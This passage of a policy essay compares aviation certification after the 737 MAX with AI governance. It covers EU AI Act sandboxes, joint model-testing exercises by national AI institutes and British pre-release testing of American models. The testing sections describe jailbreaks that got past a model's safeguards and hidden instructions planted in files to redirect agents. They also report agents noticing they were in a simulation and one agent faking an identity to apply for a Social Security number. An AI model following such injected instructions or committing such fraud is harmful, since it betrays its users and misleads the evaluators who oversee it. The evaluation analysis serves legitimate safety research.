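On 1 April 2019 EASA told the FAA that it would examine Boeing's corrections itself and look for similar weaknesses in the rest of the flight controls. In September, according to City AM's *Boeing 737 Max*, EASA's director, Patrick Ky, gave the European Parliament a list of the conditions the agency had set for the Americans, and the agency insisted on running its own tests. Eurasia Review's *EU Watchdog Wants Own Safety Tests On Grounded Boeings* called this a break with the convention that aviation regulators accept each other's assessments. AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could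 Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019) reported that Ky expected other authorities to want a "second opinion" on American approvals too.

EASA's engineers audited Boeing and the company that supplied the flight-control computer. Its pilots tested failures in simulators, and some results differed from the outcomes Boeing had recorded as expected. EASA also checked the hazard assessments for six systems. It found nothing unsafe in the systems, but the documents were poor enough that it questioned whether Boeing had followed accepted practice.

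Even this "entirely independent" review relied on the other authorities' tests for one type of failure, because the pandemic limited access to Boeing's simulator. EASA planned to finish its own tests later.

On 18 November 2020, the FAA issued its conditions for returning the 737 MAX to service. EASA issued its own ten weeks later, on 27 January 2021. In a related directive for foreign airlines, EASA (2021) noted that it had not adopted the FAA's directive.

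The physical changes to the aircraft were the same in the United States and Europe, according to Engineering News' *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX*, but Europe added some limits on how airlines could use it. For instance, EASA banned a type of high-precision approach because simulator tests had not fully shown that it would be safe after a sensor failure. It also allowed pilots one second, instead of half a second, to recognise an autopilot problem, and raised the minimum height for using the autopilot accordingly.

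The similarity between the final European and American lists is a poor measure of what Europe's 20-month review achieved. EASA had worked alongside the FAA, Canada and Brazil throughout, so some European demands may already have been in the American list. Passengers and airlines had also lost confidence in the FAA's judgement, and a second agency that only repeated that judgement would have done little to restore their confidence.

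EASA also used its approval to get promises from Boeing. FlightGlobal reported that EASA had asked Boeing to consider a third angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing declined and proposed other improvements to the sensor system, which it would develop within two years. EASA tied these improvements to its approval of a later model, the 737-10.

That approval took much longer than planned. The FAA itself did not certify the 737-10 until October 2026, according to *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification* (Haynes, 2026). When a condition is tied to a particular model, a delay to that model may also delay the condition.

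### What changed afterwards

The agencies continued to rely on each other. The clearest change is in the lists of topics that trigger a technical validation. EASA added system safety requirements to its list for American airliners. In April 2022, the FAA added human factors (how people interact with the aircraft) to its list for European airliners.

These additions address real weaknesses in the MAX review, but they may not catch another system like MCAS. The procedures also treat "novel applications of existing technology" as a trigger, but a technology doesn't automatically count as novel the first time it is used on a product line. Boeing had based MCAS on data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft, so it could have argued that the system was familiar, even under today's wording.

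The FAA seems to have changed more in how it supervises Boeing. When it certified another model, the 737-7, in August 2026, it stressed that its own staff had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, system safety and crew alerts (FAA, 2026). That should also help foreign regulators, who still depend heavily on the home country's review.

A government that can refuse foreign approvals on safety grounds can also threaten to reject safe aircraft in a trade dispute. President Trump said he was "decertifying" all Canadian-made aircraft, although he had no direct legal mandate to do so, according to ch-aviation's *Trump threatens to "decertify" Canadian aircraft*. After trade talks collapsed in August 2026, he claimed Canada had held up Gulfstream's jets for ten years to protect a Canadian competitor. The Canadian Press' *Fact check* (2026) judged the claim misleading.

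### How far this carries over to AI models

The security arrangement limits how much countries rely on foreign certificates, because developers can choose their tester and testers may differ. American and European aviation agencies rely on each other much more, and manufacturers can't choose their regulator. Yet the worst failure happened in aviation. Preventing firms from choosing their regulator doesn't help much if the regulator they must use is understaffed and other countries rely on its work.

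In this respect, frontier AI looks more like aviation. Most leading developers are American, so foreign governments will often depend on what an American agency or the developer itself chooses to show them.

The security arrangement suggests that governments could start cautiously, by recognising foreign results only for narrow tests with detailed instructions and treating broader claims, such as "this model is safe to release", as information. But AI testers have few settled methods that give comparable results, so there would be little to recognise at first.

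Publishing the tests would cause another problem. A disk-encryption product that passes a well-designed public test probably protects the data, but a model that refuses 500 published requests for help with a cyberattack may still comply with an unpublished one, because its developer can train it on the published ones. AI testers would probably have to share their methods but keep many of the questions secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to check that two institutes did the same work.

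Models also change too often for certificates that last five years. Security certifiers handle updates by naming an exact version, such as "Junos OS 24.2R2". An AI developer might change a model's safeguards a week after a test, or connect the same model to a web browser and a company's email. A foreign government might then learn very little from the test result about what people are using.

MCAS became dangerous through changes that the safety documents didn't keep up with. The panel that reviewed it wanted regulators to evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft. Doing this for every small update to an AI model would be impractical. Governments could instead borrow the idea of triggers from aviation and require new tests when, say, a developer gives a model new tools or weakens a safeguard. They should let the host country decide whether a trigger applies, since the developer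 and its home regulator may both have overlooked the change that matters.

Europe's power to refuse an aircraft is the hardest part of the aviation system to copy for AI. EASA could keep every 737 MAX out of European skies, and the agreement with the FAA preserved its right to see design information. Most AI institutes have neither power. Even a government that gave its institute both could enforce them only against some models. It might order a company to switch off a service that runs in the company's own data centres, but it has no equivalent way to stop people using a model that anyone can download.

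## AI sandboxes under the EU AI Act

The European Union has more legal power over AI than most governments. Its AI Act, a 2024 law, puts heavy duties on firms that sell "high-risk" systems, such as software that filters job applicants. Before selling one, a firm must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. The firm assesses the system, in some cases with an outside body, and declares that it complies, but doesn't need a licence from a public authority.

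The Act also requires every member state to provide a sandbox where firms can prepare for this. Several scholars expect firms to look for the easiest one. They may be right about start-ups, but developers of frontier models have much less choice under the Act, because the European Commission supervises their models itself.

### From application to exit report

A member state can open its own sandbox, set one up with other countries, or join an existing one that serves its firms equally well. *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, on ai-act-law.eu, reproduces these options as amended in 2026.

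Suppose a Danish start-up has written a program that ranks job applicants. The start-up applies to a sandbox and agrees with the authority that runs it on a plan for the test's aims, methods and length. The test may involve real job applicants if both sides agree on safeguards. The authority advises the start-up on how to comply with the Act, and can suspend the test if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce.

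At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the start-up's activities and their results. The start-up can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully.

A firm that keeps to its sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act. It also cannot be fined under other laws, such as data protection law, if the authorities responsible for them took an active part in the sandbox and gave guidance. The firm must still compensate anyone its experiment harms.

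AI sandboxes under the EU AI Act don't relax any rules, unlike some fintech sandboxes. Deirdre Ahern of Trinity College Dublin suggests in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that this and worries about confidentiality could each deter firms from joining.

### What an exit report is worth abroad

National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, and the outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems must take an exit report "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up assessments "to a reasonable extent". Neither group has to agree with the report's conclusions.

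If a firm follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has formally adopted for showing compliance, regulators presume that its system complies with the matching parts of the Act. An exit report is less useful to the firm because it creates no such presumption.

*Article 58*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to write rules that make participation in any country's sandbox "mutually and uniformly recognised", with the same legal effects across the EU. In practice, a Maltese exit report should count for as much in Germany as a German one, but neither is an approval. A Maltese exit report might get a firm's AI product through an assessment somewhat faster, whereas a crypto licence from Malta lets a firm sell in 30 countries.

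The protection from fines may be worth more to a firm. Article 57 rules out fines by "the authorities", without limiting the term to authorities in the country that ran the sandbox. If participation has the same effects in every member state, lenient guidance from one authority could protect a firm from fines in a stricter country.

The scope of this protection is unclear. The sentence on fines refers only to "prospective providers", which suggests firms that aren't yet selling the product, and it doesn't specify whether the protection continues after the test ends. The protection also covers only fines, so a stricter country could presumably still order changes to the product.

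### Late sandboxes and missing rules

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed several of the AI Act's deadlines, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| What takes effect | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| A working sandbox for every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
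| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The last sandboxes may therefore open only four months before the first high-risk rules apply. Under Article 58, authorities are expected to answer applications within three months. A firm that applied on the first day and waited that long would have one month left to test. It might sensibly go to a country whose sandbox opened earlier, so its choice would not be evidence that the country was lenient.

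There is no reliable public figure for how many of the Act's sandboxes are operating. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, must keep a public list of planned and existing sandboxes, but countries are not required to have one until August 2027.

The common rules are late too. The Commission drafted them in its *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), and the EU's data protection supervisor commented on the draft in March 2026 (EDPS, 2026). In April, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) noted that the Commission still hadn't adopted them. Countries were having to design sandboxes and recruit staff without common rules.

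The July amendments then required the rules to also cover the role of data protection authorities and how countries should coordinate. There appears to have been no final version by early December.

The amendments also allow the AI Office to run an EU-wide sandbox. According to the law firm CMS, this sandbox would have started in 2028 under the Commission's original proposal. The final law says only that the AI Office "may" set one up and gives no date, and there is no sign that it has done so.

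### Why scholars expect firms to shop around

Two authorities might read the Act's requirement for human oversight differently. One might tell the Danish start-up that a recruiter must review every rejected application, while the other might require a review of only one in fifty. The start-up would save a lot of money by following the second authority's advice, and doing so in good faith would protect it from fines.

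Ahern warns of this "sandbox arbitrage". She worries that different national approaches will undermine a uniform reading of the Act, and notes that countries open sandboxes early partly to attract AI businesses. She doesn't want a single central sandbox, but thinks the EU needs to coordinate the national ones much more actively.

A country can also be lenient by accident, if its authority has too few experts. The European Parliamentary Research Service points out that some authorities may get more resources than others, and that AI firms might choose the less stringent sandboxes. An authority with two AI specialists will probably miss problems that one with twenty would find.

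*Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes' ecosystem* (Longo, Bagni and Seferi, 2025) recommends joint sandboxes instead of nearly 30 separate ones. Countries could pool scarce experts, and firms would have a single place to apply and fewer schemes to choose between. The partner countries could build on existing cross-border projects, such as the EU's AI Factories, which offer supercomputers for AI development. To keep access fair, they could agree beforehand on how many places each country's firms get, or admit firms in proportion to applications from each country.

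Whether joint sandboxes reduce arbitrage depends on how the partner countries choose a common level of strictness. Suppose each country's strictness is a random score from 0 to 100. The most lenient of 27 national sandboxes would then score about 4 on average. If the countries formed five joint sandboxes and each adopted the average score of its members, the most lenient would score roughly 35. But if each adopted the score of its most lenient member, the lowest score would still be about 4, because the most lenient country would set the level for its whole group.

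Longo and colleagues want the partner authorities to be equally involved in running a joint sandbox, but this doesn't settle whose decision prevails when they disagree. They also acknowledge that few joint sandboxes exist, particularly for AI. One reason may be the difficulty of agreeing on how to run them. In the Global Financial Innovation Network, firms waited while regulators worked out confidentiality and staffing. A country that opened its sandbox early to attract firms also has little reason to merge it with its neighbours'.

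### Why the incentive may be weak

Sandbox participation is voluntary, and the ordinary route to market is a conformity assessment, which many firms can carry out themselves. A firm that mainly wants to avoid scrutiny can therefore skip the sandbox, which is easier than finding a lenient authority in another country.

The ordinary route isn't ready yet, though. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had been published, on quality management. Until the others appear, firms have more reason to want an authority's advice and to care which authority gives it.

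National authorities also remain responsible for products sold in their own countries. If the Danish start-up tests its program in Lithuania and sells it in Germany, German officials can still examine it. This power is probably the strongest protection against sandbox arbitrage, as long as the officials have the time and skill to use it. Under the crypto passport, by contrast, the host regulator has to leave most decisions to the home regulator.

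Common rules would help if the Commission adopted them, but they have to serve two conflicting aims. Under Article 58, procedures should be "streamlined across the Union", but national authorities should also have as much flexibility as possible in running their sandboxes. The more they use that flexibility, the more the sandboxes will differ, which gives firms more to choose between.

On 4 December 2026, member states agreed on a separate set of principles for sandboxes of all kinds (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The Commission had proposed them in September. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Because the principles aren't binding, they won't stop a country from seeking a reputation for a lenient sandbox.

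There seems to be no public case of a firm choosing one of the Act's sandboxes over another because it was easier. Longo and colleagues make a theoretical argument and cite no such case. The lack of cases is weak evidence either way, because many countries haven't opened a sandbox yet and the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

Such a case might also stay hidden. The Commission and the board of member-state representatives can read an exit report only if the firm agrees, and publishing it requires the consent of both the firm and the authority. Authorities must tell the AI Office when they suspend a test or a firm's participation, but neither Article 57 nor Article 58 requires them to report the applicants they refuse. A firm refused in one country could therefore apply in another without the second authority knowing about the refusal. The Commission could fix this with little effort by requiring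 a shared register of applications and refusals.

### Who supervises a frontier model

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. OpenAI's GPT models are general-purpose models, while ChatGPT is a system built on them. The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so neither Ireland nor Malta can offer OpenAI a more lenient supervisor for GPT.

The AI Office also supervises most systems that a developer builds on its own model.

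| Product | Supervisor under the AI Act | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model by itself | The Commission, through the AI Office | None |
| A developer's chatbot built on its own model | AI Office | The EU-level one, if it opens |
| A start-up's hiring tool built on another company's model | National authorities | National or joint |
| A developer's medical device built on its own model | National authorities | National or joint |

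Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office's exclusive powers cover systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. Without this rule, a frontier developer might have moved a product to a sister company to get a national supervisor. The amendments also keep the EU-level sandbox separate from the national ones, so a developer shouldn't be able to choose between them for the same product.

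Frontier developers still have some choice of sandbox. National authorities keep responsibility for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and for certain systems used in critical infrastructure, policing, finance and the courts. A frontier developer that built a diagnostic device on its own model could choose the national sandbox it preferred, like any other firm. It would get advice on the device, but no assessment of whether the underlying model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

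For a few products, the developer can't choose its tester either. If a system under the AI Office's supervision needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission assigns the work to an assessor and the developer pays for it. This avoids the problem with security certificates, where developers choose the laboratories they pay. But among the high-risk uses the Act lists, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently need an outside assessment.

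A single supervisor removes the choice between regulators, but everyone then depends on that supervisor's competence. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission could demand access to frontier models from 2 August 2026 and that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. That unit has to deal with every frontier developer that sells in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by October the rules faced their first enforcement test, over incidents at AI labs.

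A shortage of specialists contributed to the problems with the 737 MAX. The amendments require the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", subject to the usual budget process, so the size of its team is still a political decision.

A country that thinks the AI Office is too slow has few options under the Act. If French officials, for example, suspect that a developer's chatbot breaks the rules, they can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. This prevents the 27 member states from giving different orders about the same chatbot, but it also means that a careful national authority can't make up for a mistake by the AI Office.

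The Act also doesn't require developers to get the AI Office's approval before they release a general-purpose model, so the EU has neither an all-must-approve rule nor a one-approval rule. Unlike Britain's AISI, the AI Office can demand access and punish violations. A developer that dislikes this supervision can still delay a release in Europe or withhold it.

### Firms that build on a frontier model

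Most firms with a real choice of sandbox use someone else's model. The national authority that runs the sandbox can examine the finished product, but it can't order the model's developer to change the model.

This could matter when many products share a flaw. Suppose 200 firms build hiring tools on the same model, and the model slightly underrates applicants with foreign names. A careful authority might discover this while testing one of the tools and make that firm correct it. The other 199 firms could keep using the model without a correction, some on the advice of less careful authorities. The AI Office might learn of the flaw from the exit report, if the firm agreed to share it, or from the authority's annual report, which could arrive many months later.

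This could happen even if every firm used its nearest sandbox, though forum shopping would make it worse. Authorities would need to tell the AI Office quickly about any problem that seems to come from the model, since only the AI Office can raise it with the developer under the Act. The developer gains little from its customers' choice of sandbox. Their products may reach the market sooner, but nobody has approved its model.

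In 2026, the Datasphere Initiative, a non-profit that studies data governance, counted 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries. None of them appears to test frontier models before release. The EU's national sandboxes won't do so even when all of them are open, because they are designed for AI systems rather than the underlying models. Governments that want to test the models themselves have mostly set up specialist institutes.

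## Joint tests by the international network of AI institutes

Ten of these institutes and government offices have worked together in an international network since November 2024. They represent Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations, although the EU's AI Office is also a regulator.

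*Need for global AI safety-testing harmony voiced at initial meeting* (Swift, 2024) reports that a key theme of the network's launch in San Francisco was the need for common testing methods and for avoiding a "patchwork" of national rules. In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that they also changed its mandate, and Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the UK became its coordinator. The new name omits "safety", but the work probably changed less than this suggests, because the network's joint exercises had always been mainly about testing methods.

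CAISI, which is part of the American standards agency NIST, participates in the network to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). NIST also promised to keep advocating for American interests and said the members' early consensus reflected much of CAISI's work. If other countries test models the way CAISI does, American developers have fewer unfamiliar tests to prepare for. NIST did not mention accepting other countries' results.

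### The three exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | US, UK and Singapore ran the tests | Every member except the US | Every member except the US |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Four unnamed models |
| Subject | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests and attempts to trick the model | Fraud, leaks of private data, hacking |
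| Languages | 14, in one of the tests | 10 | 9, in the fraud and leak tests |

Anyone could already download the three named models. The organisers didn't name the models in the third exercise, but they described at least three of the four as open and didn't mention any testing before release. Britain and the United States have tested unreleased models, but under their own agreements with developers.

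The full network does not appear to have run a fourth exercise. South Korea and Singapore ran a smaller joint test of whether AI agents leak data at work, and again found that human and automated graders disagreed, according to BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*.

All these models are far behind the current frontier, so their scores are a poor guide to the systems people use today. The disagreements between testers are more useful because they show how much a result depends on who ran the test.

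### One model with three scores

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama the same school maths problems. Singapore measured a score of 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and America 96.4%. The three teams shared their code, went through the model's answers together and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different software to pick out the final number. After they corrected for this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

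This gap came from something close to a bug, and the institutes worked together to fix it within weeks. The gap in the reading test was harder to remove. That test includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, explains that the three institutes deliberately wrote their instructions differently. The scores balance how much of the model's answer was right against how much of the right answer it included.

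| Tester | Instructions to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic, four worked examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 82.7 |

If a government required a score of 80, the same model would pass in the American laboratory and fail in the other two. No one made a mistake, and chance doesn't explain the difference between the American and British results, because both had margins of error below half a point. The British result is a fair measure of what a user gets from a simple request, while the American result is closer to what the model can do when somebody works at it.

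For a dangerous skill, a model passes by scoring below the mark. If the test had measured skill at hacking, and governments blocked any model that scored above 80, the American laboratory, which put the most effort into its instructions, would have blocked Llama, and the other two would have let it through. A developer looking for a lenient tester could therefore choose one that doesn't try very hard, which is much less visible to outsiders than a more lenient pass mark.

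### Who does the grading

In the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some were requests for help with crimes, copyright violations or finding private information, and others were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and had another AI model grade the answers. People who knew each language then graded the answers again, and their grades determined the final scores. On average, they found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

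Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the automated grader disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%. Often, a model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the grader treated the warning as sufficient.

In one set of 400 Japanese answers from a single model, human graders rejected 81 and the automated grader rejected 41. All 41 were among the 81, so the automated grader approved 40 answers that people rejected. If a government required 85% of answers to be acceptable, this model would pass with the automated grader (90%) but fail with human graders (80%).

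The human grade is not necessarily the right one. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. On a question about disabling copyright protection, the French and English graders read similar answers but disagreed on whether the detail was enough to act on.

The right grade can also depend on the country. One prompt tested whether the models would respect the copyright of T.S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". The Canadian grader pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, 50 years after his death. It hasn't expired in Britain, where protection lasts 70 years. A British laboratory could therefore correctly fail a model for printing the poem, and a Canadian one could correctly pass it.

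Graders disagreed more in the third exercise, which tested agents (models that can use tools to carry out a task). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that in the fraud and data-leak tests, one automated grader disagreed with people on about 23% of tasks on average and another on about 28%. Agents are harder to grade because a grader has to judge a whole series of actions. For instance, some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure, while some automated graders counted it as a pass because the agent hadn't finished.

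Part of the increase may instead be due to a change in how the automated grades were displayed. In the second exercise, the human graders could see the automated grade, which probably led some of them to give a similar one. For the third, the organisers moved the automated grades to a separate sheet.

A laboratory can't correct its automated grader's scores by subtracting a fixed amount, because the graders were more lenient than people in most languages but both were stricter in Mandarin.

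### What counts as a pass

The fraud and data-leak tests had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. In a third group, the request was harmless but the agent could make a careless mistake in carrying it out, such as posting a list of messages that included a password.

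*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average pass rate of 46% for one agent and 23% for the other. Not all the failures involved harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in the third group, couldn't get its tools to work. In English, the agents made execution errors in about 30% of the harmless tasks. Another laboratory could reasonably leave such errors out of a safety score, and would get a much higher pass rate from the same behaviour.

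A model can also look safe because it writes poorly in the language being tested. In the second exercise, some answers in Telugu were so garbled that graders could mark them as harmless. A later version that wrote better Telugu might do worse on the same test.

The agents also sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while advising that such simulations should be used responsibly. Graders have to decide whether this is fraud or role-play, and their decision may not predict what the agent would do with a real application.

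### Settings and attempts

The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests, in which an agent had to find a short piece of hidden text by breaking into a system or cracking a code. The testers gave each agent ten attempts per task and then varied one setting at a time.

Many changes made little difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million tokens (pieces of words) to 5 million, hardly improved its results. Removing one of its tools had little effect overall, because the agents usually found another way to do the task. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to compare results, but the evidence is limited to two older models on two sets of tasks.

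Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, had a bigger effect on one of the models. On the easier set of tasks, the average score of "Model E" fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings, while "Model F" was largely unaffected. UK AISI's summary reverses the two models, but the detailed figures all show the drop in Model E. Laboratories therefore can't assume that a single agreed temperature is equally fair to every model.

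The number of attempts mattered more than any of these. Model F solved 45 of the 79 easier tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. If one laboratory counted a task as solved when the agent managed it at least once in ten attempts, and another only when the agent managed it every time, the first laboratory's score for Model F would be 57 percentage points higher from the same data. For Model E, the difference would be 49 points.

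The first rule suits a test for danger, because a hacker can try ten times and needs to succeed only once. The second suits a company that wants an agent to check its security every night and needs the agent to work every time.

Problems in the test environment, rather than the agents, caused some failures. A keyword search found possible problems, such as missing files or a lack of internet access, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the instructions named a file that didn't exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. If a laboratory doesn't fix such problems, it will underestimate what a dangerous model can do.

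### The same model in another language

Models can also behave differently depending on the user's language. In the second exercise, Japan's institute measured how often two models could be tricked into ignoring their instructions. Attempts on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%. South Korea counted 127 attacks that worked in only one of the two languages it tested, 98 of them in Korean.

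Both models protected private information less well in English than in the language where each did best, by about 8 points for one and 14 for the other.

If a British laboratory passes a model in English and a Japanese laboratory fails it in Japanese, both may therefore be correct about their own users. Better methods won't remove this difference, because the model itself behaves differently in the two languages, so Japan would still need a test in Japanese, whoever ran it.

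### Why this decides whether recognition is possible

A government can reasonably recognise a foreign result if its own laboratory would have reached about the same one. In the reading test, the British and American scores for one model differed by 9.4 points. In the second exercise, the average scores of two models differed by 11.4 points. The comparison is rough because the tests were very different, but it suggests that choosing another laboratory can change a score almost as much as choosing another model.

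Rankings may be more reliable than scores. In the fraud and data-leak tests, one agent did better than the other in every language. Laboratories could therefore test a well-known older model alongside the new one and report the difference. This only works if a laboratory's choices affect both models equally, but Models E and F responded very differently to temperature.

Laboratories could also remove most of the gaps by agreeing to use identical settings and instructions, but they would then lose the benefit of working separately. Singapore found the problem in its maths test because two other teams had run the test differently. If all three had used the same limits and software, they would have agreed on a score that was several points too low.

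### What the members agreed in 2026

In February 2026 the network published eight practices that its members agree on, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, and choose between measuring a model's best performance and its typical performance. They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check the quality of their results and state how uncertain they are. Each test should have its own description in the report, with main findings that a non-specialist can follow. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures.

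These points are hard to object to, and the five questions that members left open are more informative: whether each test should start from a theory of how harm would come about, what to do first with limited money, what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole product and not just the model inside it. Recognition would depend on at least the questions about information sharing and templates, because a country can't check a foreign result if the tester won't share the details, and it can't easily compare reports with different contents.

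Three members have since published their own answers, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about material such as test questions on biological weapons. France's institute wants evaluators to first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. Singapore's institute writes about testing whole products.

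The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed with its first detailed guidance in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automated grading. It builds mainly on guidance from NIST, so the Americans have had some success in spreading their methods.

Much of it is useful practical advice. Evaluators should keep 20–30% of the questions unseen until they have finished adjusting their instructions, so that they don't tune the instructions to the questions they will report on. They should compare automated grades with human ones on a sample, and record all the settings they tried, including those they rejected.

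The guidance requires comparable scoring in every case, with the same criteria and the same graders. It allows evaluators to vary how they get answers from a model depending on the purpose of the test. This rule is sensible, but it would not have eliminated the gap in the reading test. All three institutes reported the same kind of score and differed only in their instructions, so evaluators could follow the guidance and still get scores more than nine points apart.

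Evaluators are also advised to check, before a full test, that their early results roughly match the developer's published scores, and to investigate any large difference. This helps them notice when they are running a faulty copy of the model. But it could also make them less independent, because a tester that looks for faults only when its score differs from the developer's will tend to end up with the developer's score.

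The guidance leaves out most of the tests that matter for deciding whether a frontier model is dangerous. It doesn't cover red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards, or tests of agents. It also excludes propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps someone do harm compared with, say, an internet search. It doesn't cover how to interpret results either, so it offers no common pass mark. Members plan to work on agents next.

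Leaving these out was probably wise, since the third exercise had shown how unsettled agent testing was. But the network still lacks detailed shared instructions, like those Common Criteria relies on, for the most serious risks.

### No certificate to shop for

The network develops shared methods but doesn't approve anything. It issues no certificates, and no member has agreed to accept another's results. Developers don't apply to it. The institutes chose the models themselves, mostly ones they could download without asking permission. In the second and third exercises, they didn't publish which model got which score, so no developer could advertise a good result.

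A developer therefore has nothing to gain from finding the most lenient member. Because this has left no opportunity for forum shopping, we can't tell from the network's record whether shared testing reduces it.

The July guidance could change this a little, because its readers include private evaluators, whom a developer might choose and pay. The developer could hire the evaluator that tries least hard to draw out a model's dangerous skills, and might still truthfully advertise that the evaluator followed international best practice. An informed reader could notice the lack of effort in the evaluator's record of the settings it tried, provided the developer lets the evaluator publish that record.

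## British testing of American models and the US government's control of access

Outside the international network, Britain also tests American models before their release. Its access depends on the goodwill of the developers and, as became clear in 2026, of the US government.

In April 2024 Britain and the United States signed a memorandum between their AI safety institutes, which later became AISI and CAISI. They agreed to test advanced models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The agreement took effect immediately, and both governments promised to seek similar agreements with other countries, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*.

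### What the institutes could do in 2024

The institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release that year. They examined how well each model could hack, handle biology problems and write software. Each institute ran its own tests and shared its findings with the other and with the developer. To test hacking, the American institute used public challenges, while the British institute also used private ones. The private challenges made it easier to tell whether a model was skilled or had seen the public ones in training.

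The American institute also tried to get past Claude's safeguards and mostly succeeded, using jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) that were already public. Other models had the same weakness at the time. Anthropic released the model in October 2024, and the institutes published their report in November. The institutes could not have delayed the release, ordered a fix or insisted on seeing the next model.

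By 2025 the testers had much more access. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* says that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported voluntary work with AISI and CAISI to strengthen safeguards. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave government researchers systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information. Anthropic then changed some of its defences because of what the researchers found. Testers who get only the finished product can still find problems, but the developer has to fix them while people are using the model.

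In a May 2026 column, *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*, Olson (2026) argued that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI. Five weeks later, the US government cut off foreign access to two of the models Britain most wanted to examine.

### The June directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards so that security specialists can use it to find and fix software flaws.

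At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026) notes that it was the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

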